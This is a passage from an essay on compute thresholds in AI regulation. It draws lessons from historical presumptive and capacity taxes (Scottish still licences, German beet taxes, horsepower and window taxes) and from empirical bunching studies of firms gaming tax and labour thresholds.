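**Low substitutability.** Each dangerous model that is redesigned to fall below the line saves one review but adds one miss, raising the cost by 19. The line is still slightly cheaper than universal review after two such redesigns, at 98, but not after three, at 117. The last row of the table shows that if developers get below the line by making models that really are less dangerous, the rule does better than if they hadn't responded.

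**Measurement must be cheap.** The line saves 40 compared with universal review, but the regulator must know the compute of all 100 models to apply it. If measuring compute costs more than 0.4 per model, the saving is gone.

Suppose missing a dangerous model does 20 times as much harm as flagging a harmless one. Lowering the compute threshold to catch one more dangerous model is then worthwhile even if it also flags 18 more harmless ones. If most flagged models turn out to be dangerous, the regulator has probably set the threshold too high.

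**Slow or predictable drift.** If better algorithms let one more dangerous model fall under the line each year, the line stops being worthwhile in the third year. Drift also pushes harmless models over the line as compute gets cheaper and ordinary developers use more of it. If 20 more of them cross every year, the cost reaches 100 after two years. A regulator who can predict the drift can move the line on a schedule, but one who learns about it from accidents can move it only after missed models have caused harm.

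The example makes universal review look more practical than it usually is. With another 900 small, harmless models, reviewing every model would cost 1,000, while the line would still cost 60, or 136 after the four redesigns. A line is most useful when there are many small models and few are dangerous.

Imperfect reviews also strengthen the case for the line. If reviews detected only half of the dangerous models, the line in the original example would cost 140 with no redesigns, while reviewing every model would cost 200, the same as reviewing none.

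### A jump or a gradual charge

Whether developers redesign their models depends partly on how the duties increase with compute. At a notch, all the duties take effect at once. Suppose that crossing 10²⁵ FLOP brings duties that cost a developer $5 million, and that each extra 10²⁴ FLOP beyond the line is worth $1 million in profit. Training a model at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then earn an extra $3 million but cost $5 million, so the developer would do better to stop at the line. No developer would choose to train between 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and those who would otherwise have done so would bunch just below the line.

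A smooth charge of $0.2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP would come to the same $5 million for a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the charge would rise gradually, developers would have no reason to bunch. Each would give up only the last bit of compute, where the extra profit was less than the charge. This would distort each developer's decision less than a notch distorts the decisions of the few developers near it. But the charge would affect every developer, including those whose models are too small to be a concern, and the authority would have to measure the compute they all use.

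A kink is an intermediate case, where the tax rate changes but the bill does not jump. The minimum tax that Best and colleagues study has one. In the earlier example, a firm whose profit is exactly 20 percent of turnover owes the same under both taxes. If its margin falls slightly, it moves to the turnover tax without a sudden rise in its bill. Kinks can also cause bunching, though firms gain less from it than at a notch.

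Smooth charges suit harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. Reviews are harder to scale this way, because much of the cost of a review is the same for any model and a small fraction of a review is of little use. Slemrod and Yitzhaki treat exemptions for small firms as a kind of presumptive tax, meant to avoid the cost of monitoring taxpayers who would yield little revenue. Compute thresholds have the same purpose, which is a good reason for regulators to accept a notch. Some writers have proposed levies on compute, but a levy by itself would not reveal whether any particular model was dangerous.

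When a threshold determines whether people are scrutinized rather than how much tax they owe, they can respond by changing what they report. Balestrino and Galmarini describe an Italian rule that spared professionals and small businesses from audits if they reported at least a presumed income, calculated from their input costs. Virtually all of them reported the presumed figure, which in normal years was well below what they really earned. The rule saved the tax office many audits but left it with little information about these people's incomes. Developers who report compute below a regulatory threshold also avoid scrutiny, so they have a similar reason to report a figure just below it.

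### What theory leaves open

None of these models can predict how many developers will redesign their models or how dangerous the redesigned ones will be. In tax research, economists estimate how taxpayers respond from large numbers of tax returns and put those estimates into a model. Wei and Wen (2023), in *Designing a Presumptive Income Tax Based on Turnover*, use this method for countries with many unregistered businesses. They find that the best turnover tax rate is around 2.5 percent and that firms should mostly move to a profit tax somewhere between $65,000 and $95,000 of turnover. Even with so much tax experience, the top of that range is almost 50 percent higher than the bottom. A similar calculation for AI would have to rely on data from a few companies over a few years.

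Responses also depend on enforcement. Slemrod and Yitzhaki argue that governments partly choose the amount of avoidance and evasion through their audits and the way they write the rules, so economists should not treat it as fixed. A threshold that fails when developers report their own figures might work with independent checks, so evidence from one regime may not apply to another.

The cost of missing a dangerous model matters even more. In the example with 100 models and no redesigns, the line is the cheapest option only if that cost is between 2.5 and 40 times the cost of a review. Below that range it is cheaper to review nothing, and above it, to review everything.

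Suppose a review costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, the level of damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. If each missed model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the expected cost of a miss is $10 million, the price of ten reviews, and it is best to review only the models above the compute threshold. The regulator should review every model if the chance is 10 percent, and none if it is 0.1 percent. Regulators can't estimate this chance as an insurer would, because there is no long record of accidents.

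Even if people agreed on the probability of a harm, they would still have to decide how much avoiding it is worth. Multiplying the probability by the damage treats a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million. Many people would pay more than $10 million to avoid that chance, especially if the loss included lives, and how much more is partly an ethical and political question.

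## Historical taxes on stills, sugar beet and machines

From 1786, distillers in the Scottish Lowlands paid a yearly tax on the size of their stills, however much spirit they made. Parliament expected them to fill a still about once a day, but by the end of the century some could fill and empty one in a few minutes. Few capacity taxes have such full records of how producers got more out of a taxed input and how a government tried to catch up.

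### The still licence of 1786

A distiller ferments grain into a weak beer called wash, boils it in a still and condenses the vapour into spirit. Until 1784, excise officers in Scotland measured the liquid at each stage. According to Glen (1969), in *An Economic History of the Distilling Industry in Scotland, 1750-1914*, the officers presumed that 100 gallons of wash made 15 gallons of spirit. Distillers actually made about 20, and officers could seize the difference as fraudulent. The Wash Act of 1784 raised the assumed yield to 20 gallons and taxed wash at 5 pence a gallon, which came to 25 pence per gallon of spirit.

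A tax on wash works only if officers can see the wash, and in the Highlands they often couldn't. There the same Act charged a yearly licence of £1 per gallon of still capacity, so an officer had only to measure the still. In 1786 Parliament extended the licence to the Lowlands at 30 shillings (£1.50) per gallon, as an experiment due to end in 1788. The local-history site clackmannanshire.scot gives the first Lowland charge as £2 10s, but Glen's thesis, Middleton (2019) in *Mothers of Scottish Invention*, and the entry "excise, taxes, and distillation" in *The Oxford Companion to Spirits & Cocktails* all give 30 shillings.

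To set the charge, officials had to assume how often distillers would fill their stills. The Oxford Companion to Spirits & Cocktails says they assumed about four fillings a week, while Middleton says seven. Glen gives both figures, four a week for a 40-gallon still and one every 24 hours as normal practice in the Lowlands.

The law's own numbers suggest that both are right, for different regions. A Highland distiller, whose still could hold at most 40 gallons, could make 1,660 gallons of spirit a year without a surcharge. Filling a 40-gallon still four times a week takes 8,320 gallons of wash a year, which makes 1,664 gallons of spirit at the Wash Act's yield. For the Lowlands, Glen reports that officials expected the licence to bring in about 6 pence per gallon of spirit. The licence cost 30 shillings, or 360 pence, per gallon of still capacity, so they must have expected each gallon of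 capacity to produce about 60 gallons of spirit a year. At the same yield, that takes about 300 fillings, or one every working day.

### Building faster stills

A broad, shallow still exposes more of the wash to the fire, so the wash boils sooner. In Middleton's account, an English distiller visiting Leith in 1788 suggested the design to William and John Sligo, who kept it secret for a year before the Steins, Scotland's largest distilling family, found out and copied it. Glen describes one still only three or four inches deep.

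To boil the wash faster, distillers built special furnaces and burned coal, which gave far more heat than peat. Other things slowed them down too, so they used steam engines to drag chains around the bottom of the still, which kept the wash from burning, and added soap to keep down the foam. New condensers handled the rush of vapour. Some distillers also filled the still partway up its neck, which officers didn't count when they measured the still. According to Middleton, fewer than a dozen Lowland distillers could afford all this equipment.

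The speeds on record vary enormously.

| Period | Report | Equivalent in 24 hours | Told by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1786 | Assumed for the Lowlands | 1 | Glen |
| Late 1780s | Treasury allegation of more than 40 a week | About 6 | clackmannanshire.scot |
| 1790s | Allegation in a parish survey | 25 | Glen |
| 1798–99 | Parliamentary report of an 8-gallon still emptied and refilled in under five minutes | More than 288, if kept up | Glen |
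| 1797 or 1803 | One filling every three minutes | 480 | The Oxford Companion to Spirits & Cocktails; Middleton |

Another local-history site, kennetpans.info, gives a figure of up to 94 fillings in 24 hours. Much of the disagreement between the figures comes from their different dates, because stills got faster every year. Still size explains some of it too, since a small still boils sooner. The highest figures also look like records, and a distillery that once emptied a still in three minutes did not necessarily keep up that pace day and night for a year.

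Figures for Fife give a better idea of how stills were ordinarily worked. In about 1800 the county had four distilleries, whose stills held only 214 gallons between them. Glen reports an estimate, based on the malt they used, of just over 200,000 gallons of spirit a year, or about 960 gallons for each gallon of capacity. That is 16 times what the 1786 charge had assumed. At the same yield from the wash, the stills were filled about 16 times per working day, far fewer than 480.

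### The tax on a gallon of spirit

The effective tax is the licence divided by the year's output:

tax per gallon of spirit = L ÷ (0.2 × n)

Here L is the yearly licence in pence per gallon of capacity, n is the number of fillings a year, and 0.2 is the spirit, in gallons, obtained from a gallon of wash. The formula leaves out the second distillation that most spirit went through. With 300 working days, one filling a day and a licence of 360 pence, the tax is 360 ÷ 60, or 6 pence per gallon of spirit. At 16 fillings a day, it is less than a halfpenny.

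Parliament responded by raising the charge. Glen lists Lowland charges of £3 in 1788, £9 in 1793, £18 in 1795 and £54 in 1797. *The Politics of Whisky* (1997), a history of the distillers' dealings with Pitt's government, adds that legislation in 1799 and 1800 doubled the charge to £108. The table gives these charges in pence per gallon of spirit at different distilling speeds.

| Fillings per working day | 1786 (£1.50) | 1793 (£9) | 1797 (£54) | 1800 (£108) |
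|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 216 | 432 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 27 |
| 480 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The Fife figures suggest that Parliament caught up with the distillers, at least on average, although the story is usually told as one of distillers outpacing the tax. Glen gives the county's duty as £21,852, or about 25 pence per gallon of spirit. That is four times the 6 pence intended in 1786 and almost exactly what the Wash Act had charged in 1784.

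But each increase in the charge also made speed more valuable, since a distiller who had paid for the licence owed no tax on another gallon of spirit. For example, a distiller who wanted to make 60,000 gallons a year at 16 fillings a day would need a still of 62.5 gallons. Working twice as fast would halve the size needed. This would have saved £47 a year at the 1786 charge, hardly enough to pay for new furnaces, but almost £1,700 at the 1797 charge.

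Slower distillers were worse off, because Parliament adjusted the charge to keep up with the fastest stills but everyone in the Lowlands had to pay it. In 1797, a distiller who filled his still only once a day would have owed 18 shillings in tax on each gallon, when licensed whisky sold for about 7 shillings. Similarly, if a regulator lowers a compute threshold to keep up with the developers who get the most capability from each FLOP, the threshold will also cover less efficient developers whose models are much weaker.

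### Bad whisky and smuggling

Fast distilling made poor spirit. Glen cites a survey of Fife that found each still used 90 bolls of malt a week (a boll was a Scottish measure of grain), when distillers concerned mainly with quality would have needed only 60. People paid nearly twice as much for illegal whisky, which was distilled slowly from malted grain and tasted better, as for the same amount of licensed whisky.

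The licence wasn't the only cause of the bad whisky. A separate tax on malt encouraged licensed distillers to use as much unmalted grain as they could, and much of their spirit went to England, where other firms redistilled it into gin. But the licence taxed capacity regardless of flavour, so distillers had a strong reason to put speed first.

Parliament tried to protect small distillers by charging less in the Highlands. In 1797, when Lowlanders paid £54, the charge was £9 in a strip along the border and £6 10s in the more remote districts. In exchange, Highland distillers couldn't sell their whisky in the Lowlands. The border had once run down a street in Elgin, so only people on one side could buy cheap local whisky.

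Smuggling was very profitable because the charges differed so much on either side of the line. One Lowland distiller told a meeting in Edinburgh in 1797 that his men had met two carts of Highland spirit on the Glasgow road, guarded by eight or ten men with pistols and bludgeons. Some Highlanders stopped taking out licences. Campbeltown had no licensed stills between 1797 and 1817, although the surrounding district had hundreds of illicit ones.

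It is harder to say how much whisky was made illegally. Much of the evidence comes from Lowland distillers, and *The Politics of Whisky* notes that they had good reason to exaggerate. War, bad harvests and temporary bans on distilling also drove licensed firms out of business in these years.

### From stills to spirit

A parliamentary committee examined the system in 1798 and 1799. It wanted to keep the licence, which at least secured a known sum from every distiller, but also to have officers measure the spirit and settle the difference at the end of the year.

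Parliament tried something close to this in the Highlands. According to Glen, the licence of £6 10s per gallon of the still's capacity now covered 52 gallons of spirit, or 2s 6d each, and distillers owed a further duty on any gallon beyond that. They could no longer make extra spirit tax-free by working faster, so they began hiding it. In economists' terms, a real response had given way to a reporting response, which officers could at least fight by inspection.

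Historians date the end of the still licence anywhere from 1799 to 1817, because Parliament dismantled it in stages. In 1799 Parliament put a duty on each gallon of spirit but also kept a licence. Glen writes that it went back to inferring the amount of spirit from the wash in 1802, but that the licence survived in some form until 1817. Middleton says an Act of 1815 abolished the licence.

One of the intermediate laws, an Act of 1814, did particular damage by banning small stills to make inspection easier. The minimum size in the Lowlands was 2,000 gallons. The Highland minimum was lower, but one landowner, General Stewart of Garth, called the law a "complete interdict" because even the smallest legal still there would use more grain than a county had to spare. Parliament allowed 40-gallon stills again in 1816.

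The Excise Act of 1823 completed the move to taxing spirit. It cut the duty by more than half, to about 2s 4d a gallon, and charged distillers a flat £10 a year for a licence, whatever the size of their still above a 40-gallon minimum. The number of licensed distilleries rose from 111 in 1823 to more than 240 in 1825, and distillers paid duty on more than twice as much spirit in 1826 as in 1820.

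The new tax base does not account for all of this. The much lower duty would have encouraged smugglers to distil legally under almost any tax system. Landowners had also promised to help, and some of them evicted tenants who kept distilling illegally.

A rule written around one way of making something can also unintentionally hold back a better way. In the early nineteenth century, inventors were developing stills that took in wash and produced spirit continuously, with no separate fillings to count. The Oxford Companion to Spirits & Cocktails reports that the excise authorities, whose methods assumed batches, rejected many such designs until the 1823 Act.

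### Sugar beet and export refunds

The German customs union taxed sugar by the weight of the beets entering the factory. Under an 1869 law, the tax was 1.60 marks per 100 kilograms of beet. Inspectors could weigh beets at the factory gate far more easily than follow sugar through a long refining process.

Manufacturers who exported their sugar got the tax back. But by then the beets were gone, so the law refunded a fixed 18.80 marks per 100 kilograms of raw sugar, which assumed that it had taken 1,175 kilograms of beet to make. The exporter's gain was therefore:

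gain = 18.80 − 1.60 × B

B is the weight of beet actually used, in hundreds of kilograms. A factory that needed the full 1,175 kilograms to make 100 kilograms of sugar gained nothing. One that needed 1,000 kilograms paid 16 marks in tax and collected 18.80 marks from the treasury when it exported the sugar, a profit of 2.80 marks. At 900 kilograms the profit was 4.40 marks.

The tax gave factories a strong incentive to get more sugar from each beet. Some replaced presses with diffusion, a process that soaks the sugar out of sliced beet with hot water, and others found ways to recover sugar from molasses. Plant breeders selected smaller, sweeter beets, because the tax per kilogram was the same for big, watery ones. By the mid-1880s German factories typically needed less than a tonne of beet to make 100 kilograms of sugar. Output and exports grew rapidly, while the treasury's net revenue from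 sugar fell.

Germany changed its tax base in steps, as Britain had with spirits. In 1888 it halved the beet tax and added a tax on sugar sold for domestic consumption. It abolished the beet tax in 1892. Export subsidies continued, but the law now stated them openly in marks per 100 kilograms, so the government knew what it was paying.

Austria-Hungary's tax was closer to the still licence. From the 1860s it charged sugar factories according to the capacity of their equipment, measured by how much beet officials assumed it could process in a day. Manufacturers again worked the equipment faster than assumed, and they too collected export refunds on sugar on which they had paid very little tax. In one season in the mid-1870s, the refunds exceeded the entire tax. In 1878 the government made the industry guarantee a minimum net revenue, with the factories sharing any shortfall, and in 1888 it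 moved to a tax on sugar itself.

The refunds made the failure of the beet taxes more expensive than that of the still licence. Faster distilling could only push the tax on a gallon of spirit towards zero, whereas a sugar exporter with a high enough yield received more in refunds than it paid in tax. The treasury lost money on every tonne exported, so the outdated assumption did more harm as the industry grew. Any rule that pays out on an assumed conversion rate has this weakness, which is a good reason not to attach rewards or exemptions to an estimate nobody is updating.

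However, the breeding and the new processes were real improvements, and they outlasted the taxes. German manufacturers who got more sugar from a field of beets did, in a sense, deprive the finance ministry of revenue, but they weren't cheating anyone else.

### The horsepower tax

From 1921, British motorists paid £1 a year for each horsepower of their car's engine. The government didn't measure the power. It used a formula that the Royal Automobile Club had devised some years earlier:

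horsepower = D² × N ÷ 2.5

D is the bore (diameter) of each cylinder in inches, and N is the number of cylinders. A four-cylinder engine with a bore of 2.2 inches is rated at 7.7 horsepower. The Ford Model T, with four cylinders of 3.75 inches, is rated at 22.5, so the tax on it was almost three times as high.

The formula omits the length of the piston's stroke and assumes a fixed piston speed, although a longer stroke or a higher piston speed can increase an engine's power. British manufacturers therefore built engines with long, narrow cylinders, which produced more power for a given tax rating, and by the 1930s many engines produced several times their rated horsepower. The tax also favoured British cars over American ones with wide bores, and some in the British motor industry did not see this as a fault.

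Other factors, such as expensive petrol and demand for small cars, also encouraged narrow cylinders, so the tax was not the only cause. It penalised one way of making an engine more powerful. After the Second World War, the government replaced the formula for new cars, first with a charge based on cylinder volume and then, from 1948, with a flat rate that applied regardless of the engine.

### India's packing machines

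Capacity taxes on machinery have also been used in this century. Pan masala is a chewing mixture based on areca nut, which Indian manufacturers sell in huge numbers of tiny pouches, often for cash. These sales are easier to hide than the machines that fill the pouches. In 2008 India began charging a monthly excise duty on each packing machine, based on an assumed number of pouches that depended on the retail price.

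A duty per machine favours fast machines, just as a duty per gallon of still capacity favoured fast stills. In its 2015 budget, the Indian government added the machine's maximum speed to the formula, a factor the British Parliament had left out in 1786. The duty ended in 2017, when India replaced most of its excise duties with a tax on goods and services.

A levy on pan masala, in force since 1 February 2026, again taxes machines by capacity, with bands set by maximum rated speed and pouch weight. In the lowest band, for machines rated at up to 500 pouches a minute and pouches of up to 2.5 grams, the charge is 10.1 million rupees a month. The charge doubles for machines rated at 501 to 1,000 pouches a minute. Separate excise rules that took effect the same day tax chewing-tobacco packing machines in a similar way.

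Taxing machines by rated speed fixes the biggest flaw in the Scottish system, but it ignores working hours. A machine rated at 500 pouches a minute fills 21.6 million pouches if it runs day and night for 30 days, and the tax is then about 0.47 rupees a pouch. If it runs only one eight-hour shift a day, the tax is 1.40 rupees a pouch. The tax also jumps from one speed band to the next, so manufacturers gain by choosing a machine rated at exactly 500 over one rated at 510. Somebody also has to certify the rated speed, and the tax gives people a reason to understate it.

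### Why failures dominate the record

Parliaments rarely hold inquiries into taxes that work. The still licence left hundreds of pages of evidence because it was causing trouble, and historians tend to write about episodes with good sources. A sample of famous capacity taxes will therefore contain mostly failures.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 governments adopt capacity taxes and 10 of the taxes fail badly. If historians write about nine in ten of the failures but only one in 20 of the rest, the literature will contain 9 failures and 4 or 5 successes. Failures will then make up about two thirds of the taxes in the literature, compared with a tenth of all those adopted.

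These cases can still show what is possible and the order in which it tends to happen. In Scotland, Germany and Austria-Hungary, officials fixed a conversion rate, producers beat it, the government adjusted the figures, and eventually it taxed the product instead. In Scotland this took 37 years, from 1786 to 1823. But three cases chosen because they went wrong can't show how likely the sequence is or how long it would usually take.

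Scottish distillers had little reason to empty a still in three minutes until the government taxed stills by size, whereas measured algorithmic efficiency in AI has risen without a comparable rule to prompt it. The tax cases are therefore better evidence of how governments cope with drift in a proxy than of what causes it.

### Taxes that lasted

Some capacity taxes have lasted for centuries. Ports and governments have long charged ships by their tonnage, a measure of how much they can carry. Britain once calculated tonnage from a ship's length and breadth, assuming that its depth was half its breadth. Owners saved money by ordering deep, narrow ships, which sailed badly. In 1854 Britain closed this loophole by measuring the volume inside the hull, and it kept tonnage as the basis for charges. An international convention of 1969 now sets a common method for measuring tonnage.

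Several countries tax shipping companies on tonnage instead of profits. Britain has let companies choose this since 2000. Tonnage is a poor measure of profit, because a ship earns far more in a boom than in a slump, and container ports let ships make many more voyages in a year. Tonnage taxes survive partly because surveyors measure every ship anyway, and partly because the tax is low and shipowners like it.

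A tax can last a long time without being well designed. Britain's window tax lasted from 1696 to 1851, although people bricked up windows to avoid it.

The French standard profits for farmers are a more useful example, because they were reset every year to deal with drift. The system lasted for decades, until 2016. A farmer who did better than the average kept the gain untaxed, but once most farmers had adopted a better seed or machine, the average rose and so did the assessments. The charge on Lowland distillers, by contrast, did not rise for five years, until 1793, and by 1797 only the fastest distillers could afford it.

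## Statistical studies of presumptive taxes and thresholds

Tax offices keep returns from every firm that files, including the many that never cause trouble. Economists can use these returns to estimate how strongly taxpayers usually respond to a proxy or threshold, which can't be estimated from a few famous failures.

### Measuring the response to a line

Nobody can observe how large a firm would have been if a tax threshold did not exist. Economists estimate it from firms too far from the line to care about it. They sort firms into narrow bins by size, set aside the bins near the line and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve then predicts how many firms each bin near the line would normally contain. Two sums compare the prediction with the data:

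B = sum of (observed − predicted) over the bins just below the line

M = sum of (predicted − observed) over the bins just above the line

B is the excess of firms below the threshold, and M is the shortfall above it. Suppose a tax applies to firms with turnover above £80,000, and the curve predicts 100 firms in each £1,000 bin.

| Turnover (£ thousand) | Predicted | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
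| 78–79 | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| 79–80 | 100 | 240 | +140 |
| 80–81 | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| 81–82 | 100 | 30 | −70 |
| 82–83 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 83–84 | 100 | 80 | −20 |

Here B and M are both 200, which suggests that the missing firms moved below the line. If M were much larger than B, some firms would probably have closed or stopped filing returns.

Dividing B by the predicted number of firms per bin gives the size of the response, which here is two bins, or £2,000. If all firms responded alike, those between £80,000 and £82,000 would have moved, and the largest of them would have cut its turnover by £2,000.

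But 60 firms are still in that range. Suppose the tax costs £1,000 and a firm earns 50 pence on each extra pound of turnover. Any firm between £80,000 and £82,000 would make more money by shrinking to the line, yet 30 percent of them haven't. They may not know about the line, or may be unable to control their sales so precisely. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* presents a framework, developed with Henrik Kleven, that uses notches to separate such obstacles from firms' underlying willingness to respond. In the example, if only 70 percent of firms are able to respond, the estimate rises to 200 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or about 2.9 bins, so the response without the obstacles would be nearly £2,900.

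The tax bill doesn't jump at a kink, so no firm gains by moving a long way down to reach it. Economists therefore look only for an excess of firms at the kink and don't expect a gap next to it.

The method's results can depend on the choice of curve, and firms may cluster at round numbers for reasons unrelated to tax. The most convincing studies therefore check whether the cluster moves when the government moves the threshold.

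### Lines that change what firms report

Best and colleagues studied Pakistan's minimum tax using corporate tax returns from 2006 to 2010, of which 23,147 remained after they removed incomplete or inconsistent ones. Most firms owed 35 percent of profit or 0.5 percent of turnover, whichever was greater. The two amounts were equal when reported profit was 1.43 percent of turnover (0.5 ÷ 35), and many firms reported almost exactly that profit margin.

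Firms have no commercial reason to aim for a profit margin of 1.43 percent, and the clustering changed with the tax rules. Newer, smaller firms with a profit tax rate of 20 percent clustered at 2.5 percent. The original cluster disappeared when the government suspended the minimum tax in 2008, and a new one formed at 2.86 percent when the government doubled the turnover tax rate in 2010.

For the main group, the excess was 4.47 times the number of firms predicted in an average bin, and each bin was 0.214 percentage points wide. Multiplying the two gives a response of about 0.96 percentage points, which is 67 percent of the firms' reported profit at a margin of 1.43 percent. The same calculation gives 17 percent for the firms with the lower profit tax rate and 15 percent for the main group in 2010, so the headline estimate of 60 to 70 percent is the top of a wide range.

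Best and colleagues attribute the response to evasion because the turnover tax barely changed the reward for producing more. If firms had reached the 1.43 percent margin by changing their real output, a 0.5 percent tax would have had to cut their production by about two thirds. It is far more plausible that they stopped reporting false costs once costs no longer reduced their tax.

Another possible explanation for the higher reported profits is that firms that owed turnover tax may have stopped listing all their genuine costs. The tax return had 42 lines for different costs, so Best and colleagues counted how many each firm filled in. They found no drop among firms paying the turnover tax.

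They then used the estimates to simulate a switch from the 35 percent profit tax to a turnover tax of about 0.5 percent. Tax revenue rose by 74 percent with no fall in total after-tax profits. The gain was still above 60 percent when they assumed that output was far more sensitive to tax than most economists would accept.

The simulation includes the harm from each firm producing less, but not the harm that spreads through supply chains. It also doesn't estimate how many firms would close because the tax exceeded their profit. The bunching estimates don't show this either, because they describe only firms near the threshold. The study is therefore strong evidence that the turnover tax reduced evasion, but weaker evidence that it made the economy as a whole better off.

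*Is minimum the maximum?* (Shah, 2026) finds a less encouraging response to another Pakistani minimum tax. Importers who don't manufacture anything pay 16 percent VAT at the border plus an extra charge of 2 percent, later raised to 3 percent. The extra charge equals the VAT they would owe on reselling the goods at a markup of 12.5 percent, later 18.75 percent. Importers who declare a lower markup don't get the difference back. Shah finds that about half of the importers declared the presumed markup, and that they moved to the new one as soon as the government raised it.

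The importers also reported almost no sales to unregistered businesses, although estimates put Pakistan's informal sector at 20 to 35 percent of the economy. From the pattern of returns, Shah infers that many importers sell to unregistered shops, which cannot reclaim VAT, and then sell the unused tax credits to registered firms through "flying invoices" that are nearly impossible to trace. Nobody has followed the invoices to confirm this. If Shah is right, the minimum tax gave importers a figure to declare, much as Italy's presumed incomes did for small businesses.

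### The missing French firms

French firms with at least 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet other requirements. French tax returns show a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a drop at 50. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn’t always beautiful*, the size distribution of American firms has no such break.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of the rules using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. Besides the spike, they looked at how many firms there were above the threshold. The number of firms normally falls with size along a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. In France the line was lower above the threshold, even well beyond 50 employees. Using an economic model, they attributed this to a continuing cost per worker, equivalent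 to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

In the model, the rules stop productive firms from growing and reduce the demand for workers. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP. Because French wages are partly rigid, some people lose their jobs instead, and the estimated loss rises to 3.4 percent of GDP. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages without having to follow the rules.

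The spike came mostly from firms under-reporting their size. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recounted employees using the social security records that employers file for each worker. When they applied the tax return's definition of firm size to these records, the spike disappeared.

Random counting errors could blur a real spike, so they also compared the two counts firm by firm. Away from the threshold, about half of firms reported fewer employees than the social security records showed, which suggests that careless errors were common. At 50 employees the share jumped to about 70 percent. Unusually many firms with exactly 50 employees left out one person, and unusually many with 51 left out two, so that both groups reported 49. The same pattern continued for firms more than 20 employees above the threshold,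 which random errors would not explain.

Employers risked little by giving a false headcount on their tax return, because the figure did not normally affect how much tax they owed and nobody checked it. Errors in payroll records, by contrast, could lead to heavy fines, and from 2006 payroll software had to produce the records automatically (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*).

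The threshold in the labour law was based on full-time equivalents, not the headcount declared on tax returns. Outsiders couldn't calculate full-time equivalents, but anyone could look up the declared headcount online, and unions and employees seem to have relied on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent at a declared headcount of 50, but didn't jump at 50 full-time equivalents. Firms could thus avoid a legal duty by understating their declared headcount.

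This weakens the estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP, which assumes that firms respond by limiting their real size. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold up when they allow for evasion. But Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu found that firms declaring 49 employees went on to grow about as much as those declaring 50 or more. Profits fell by about €1,100 per employee at the declared threshold. The direct costs of works councils and profit sharing could explain most of this fall, and part of those costs is a transfer from owners to workers, not a loss to society.

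None of this proves that the rules are harmless, since firms would have little reason to hide an employee if a works council were no burden to them. The actual size of firms just below the threshold also changed somewhat less from year to year, which is a small sign that the rules affected real employment. But we can't tell from the spike alone how many jobs the rules prevented.

Enforcing the true count could take years. In one dispute, a company's auditor put its November 2004 workforce at 49.98 and the works council's auditor put it at 50.31. France's highest civil court settled the case in June 2017.

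### Lines that change what people build

The English window tax was meant to charge richer people more by taxing the windows of their houses. Oates and Schwab (2015), in *The Window Tax*, collected local tax records for 496 houses from 1747 to 1757, mostly in Ludlow, Shropshire. There was no window tax on a house with nine windows, but a house with ten was taxed at sixpence for every window, so the tenth window cost 60 pence, or five shillings, a year. The rate per window rose again at 15 and 20 windows.

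| Windows | Share of houses | Yearly window tax (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2% | 0 |
| 9 | 18.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 4.2% | 60 |
| 13 | 6.0% | 78 |
| 14 | 17.7% | 84 |
| 15 | 1.6% | 135 |
| 18 | 3.4% | 162 |
| 19 | 6.5% | 171 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 240 |

If houses with nine windows had been as common as those with eight or ten, they would have made up about 4.2 percent of the sample. Their actual share was 14.6 percentage points higher, a difference of about 72 houses. This is a rough estimate, because the tax also affected how many houses had ten windows. In Oates and Schwab's simulation, which accounts for this, 16.4 percent of households chose nine windows because of the tax.

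From 1761, houses with eight or nine windows also had to pay. In a second sample, of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 percent had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0 percent in the earlier sample. The second sample came from Wiltshire and Hampshire, so some of the difference could be regional, but regional taste is unlikely to explain so large a jump just below the new threshold.

These were probably real responses. Before 1747, people often covered windows until the tax collector had left. Parliament then introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice, at least 20 times the yearly tax on it. Hiding a window for a day became risky, so people who wanted to save tax had to live without it, which made the records more accurate but the houses darker.

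Car makers have also designed products around tax thresholds. The American "gas guzzler" tax applies to passenger cars that get less than 22.5 miles per gallon in official tests. It begins at $1,000 a car and rises in steps as fuel economy gets worse. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found unusually many cars just on the favourable side of the steps. Manufacturers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with small changes to an otherwise finished car.

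These changes save fuel, but very little. A car that does 22.5 miles per gallon instead of 22.4 saves about 30 gallons over 150,000 miles. If that change avoids a $1,000 tax, it is worth up to $1,000 to the manufacturer, or more than $30 per gallon saved. A car halfway between two steps gets no tax benefit from the same small improvement. A smooth tax would reward that improvement equally in both cars.

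Japan's fuel-economy rules had the worse side effect of encouraging carmakers to add weight. The rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the targets changed in steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car under 1,200 kilograms must travel 19 kilometres on a litre of fuel, but a car at or above that weight only 17. The maker of a 1,190-kilogram car can get the easier target by adding 10 kilograms, even though the extra weight makes the car burn more fuel.

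In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee studied Japan's fuel-economy targets, which were easier for heavier cars, using data on car models from 2001 to 2013. Models clustered just above the weights where the target became easier, and when the government introduced a new schedule, the clusters moved to the new steps. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars are more dangerous to other people on the road, and Ito and Sallee roughly estimated the cost of this added danger at around $1 billion a year.

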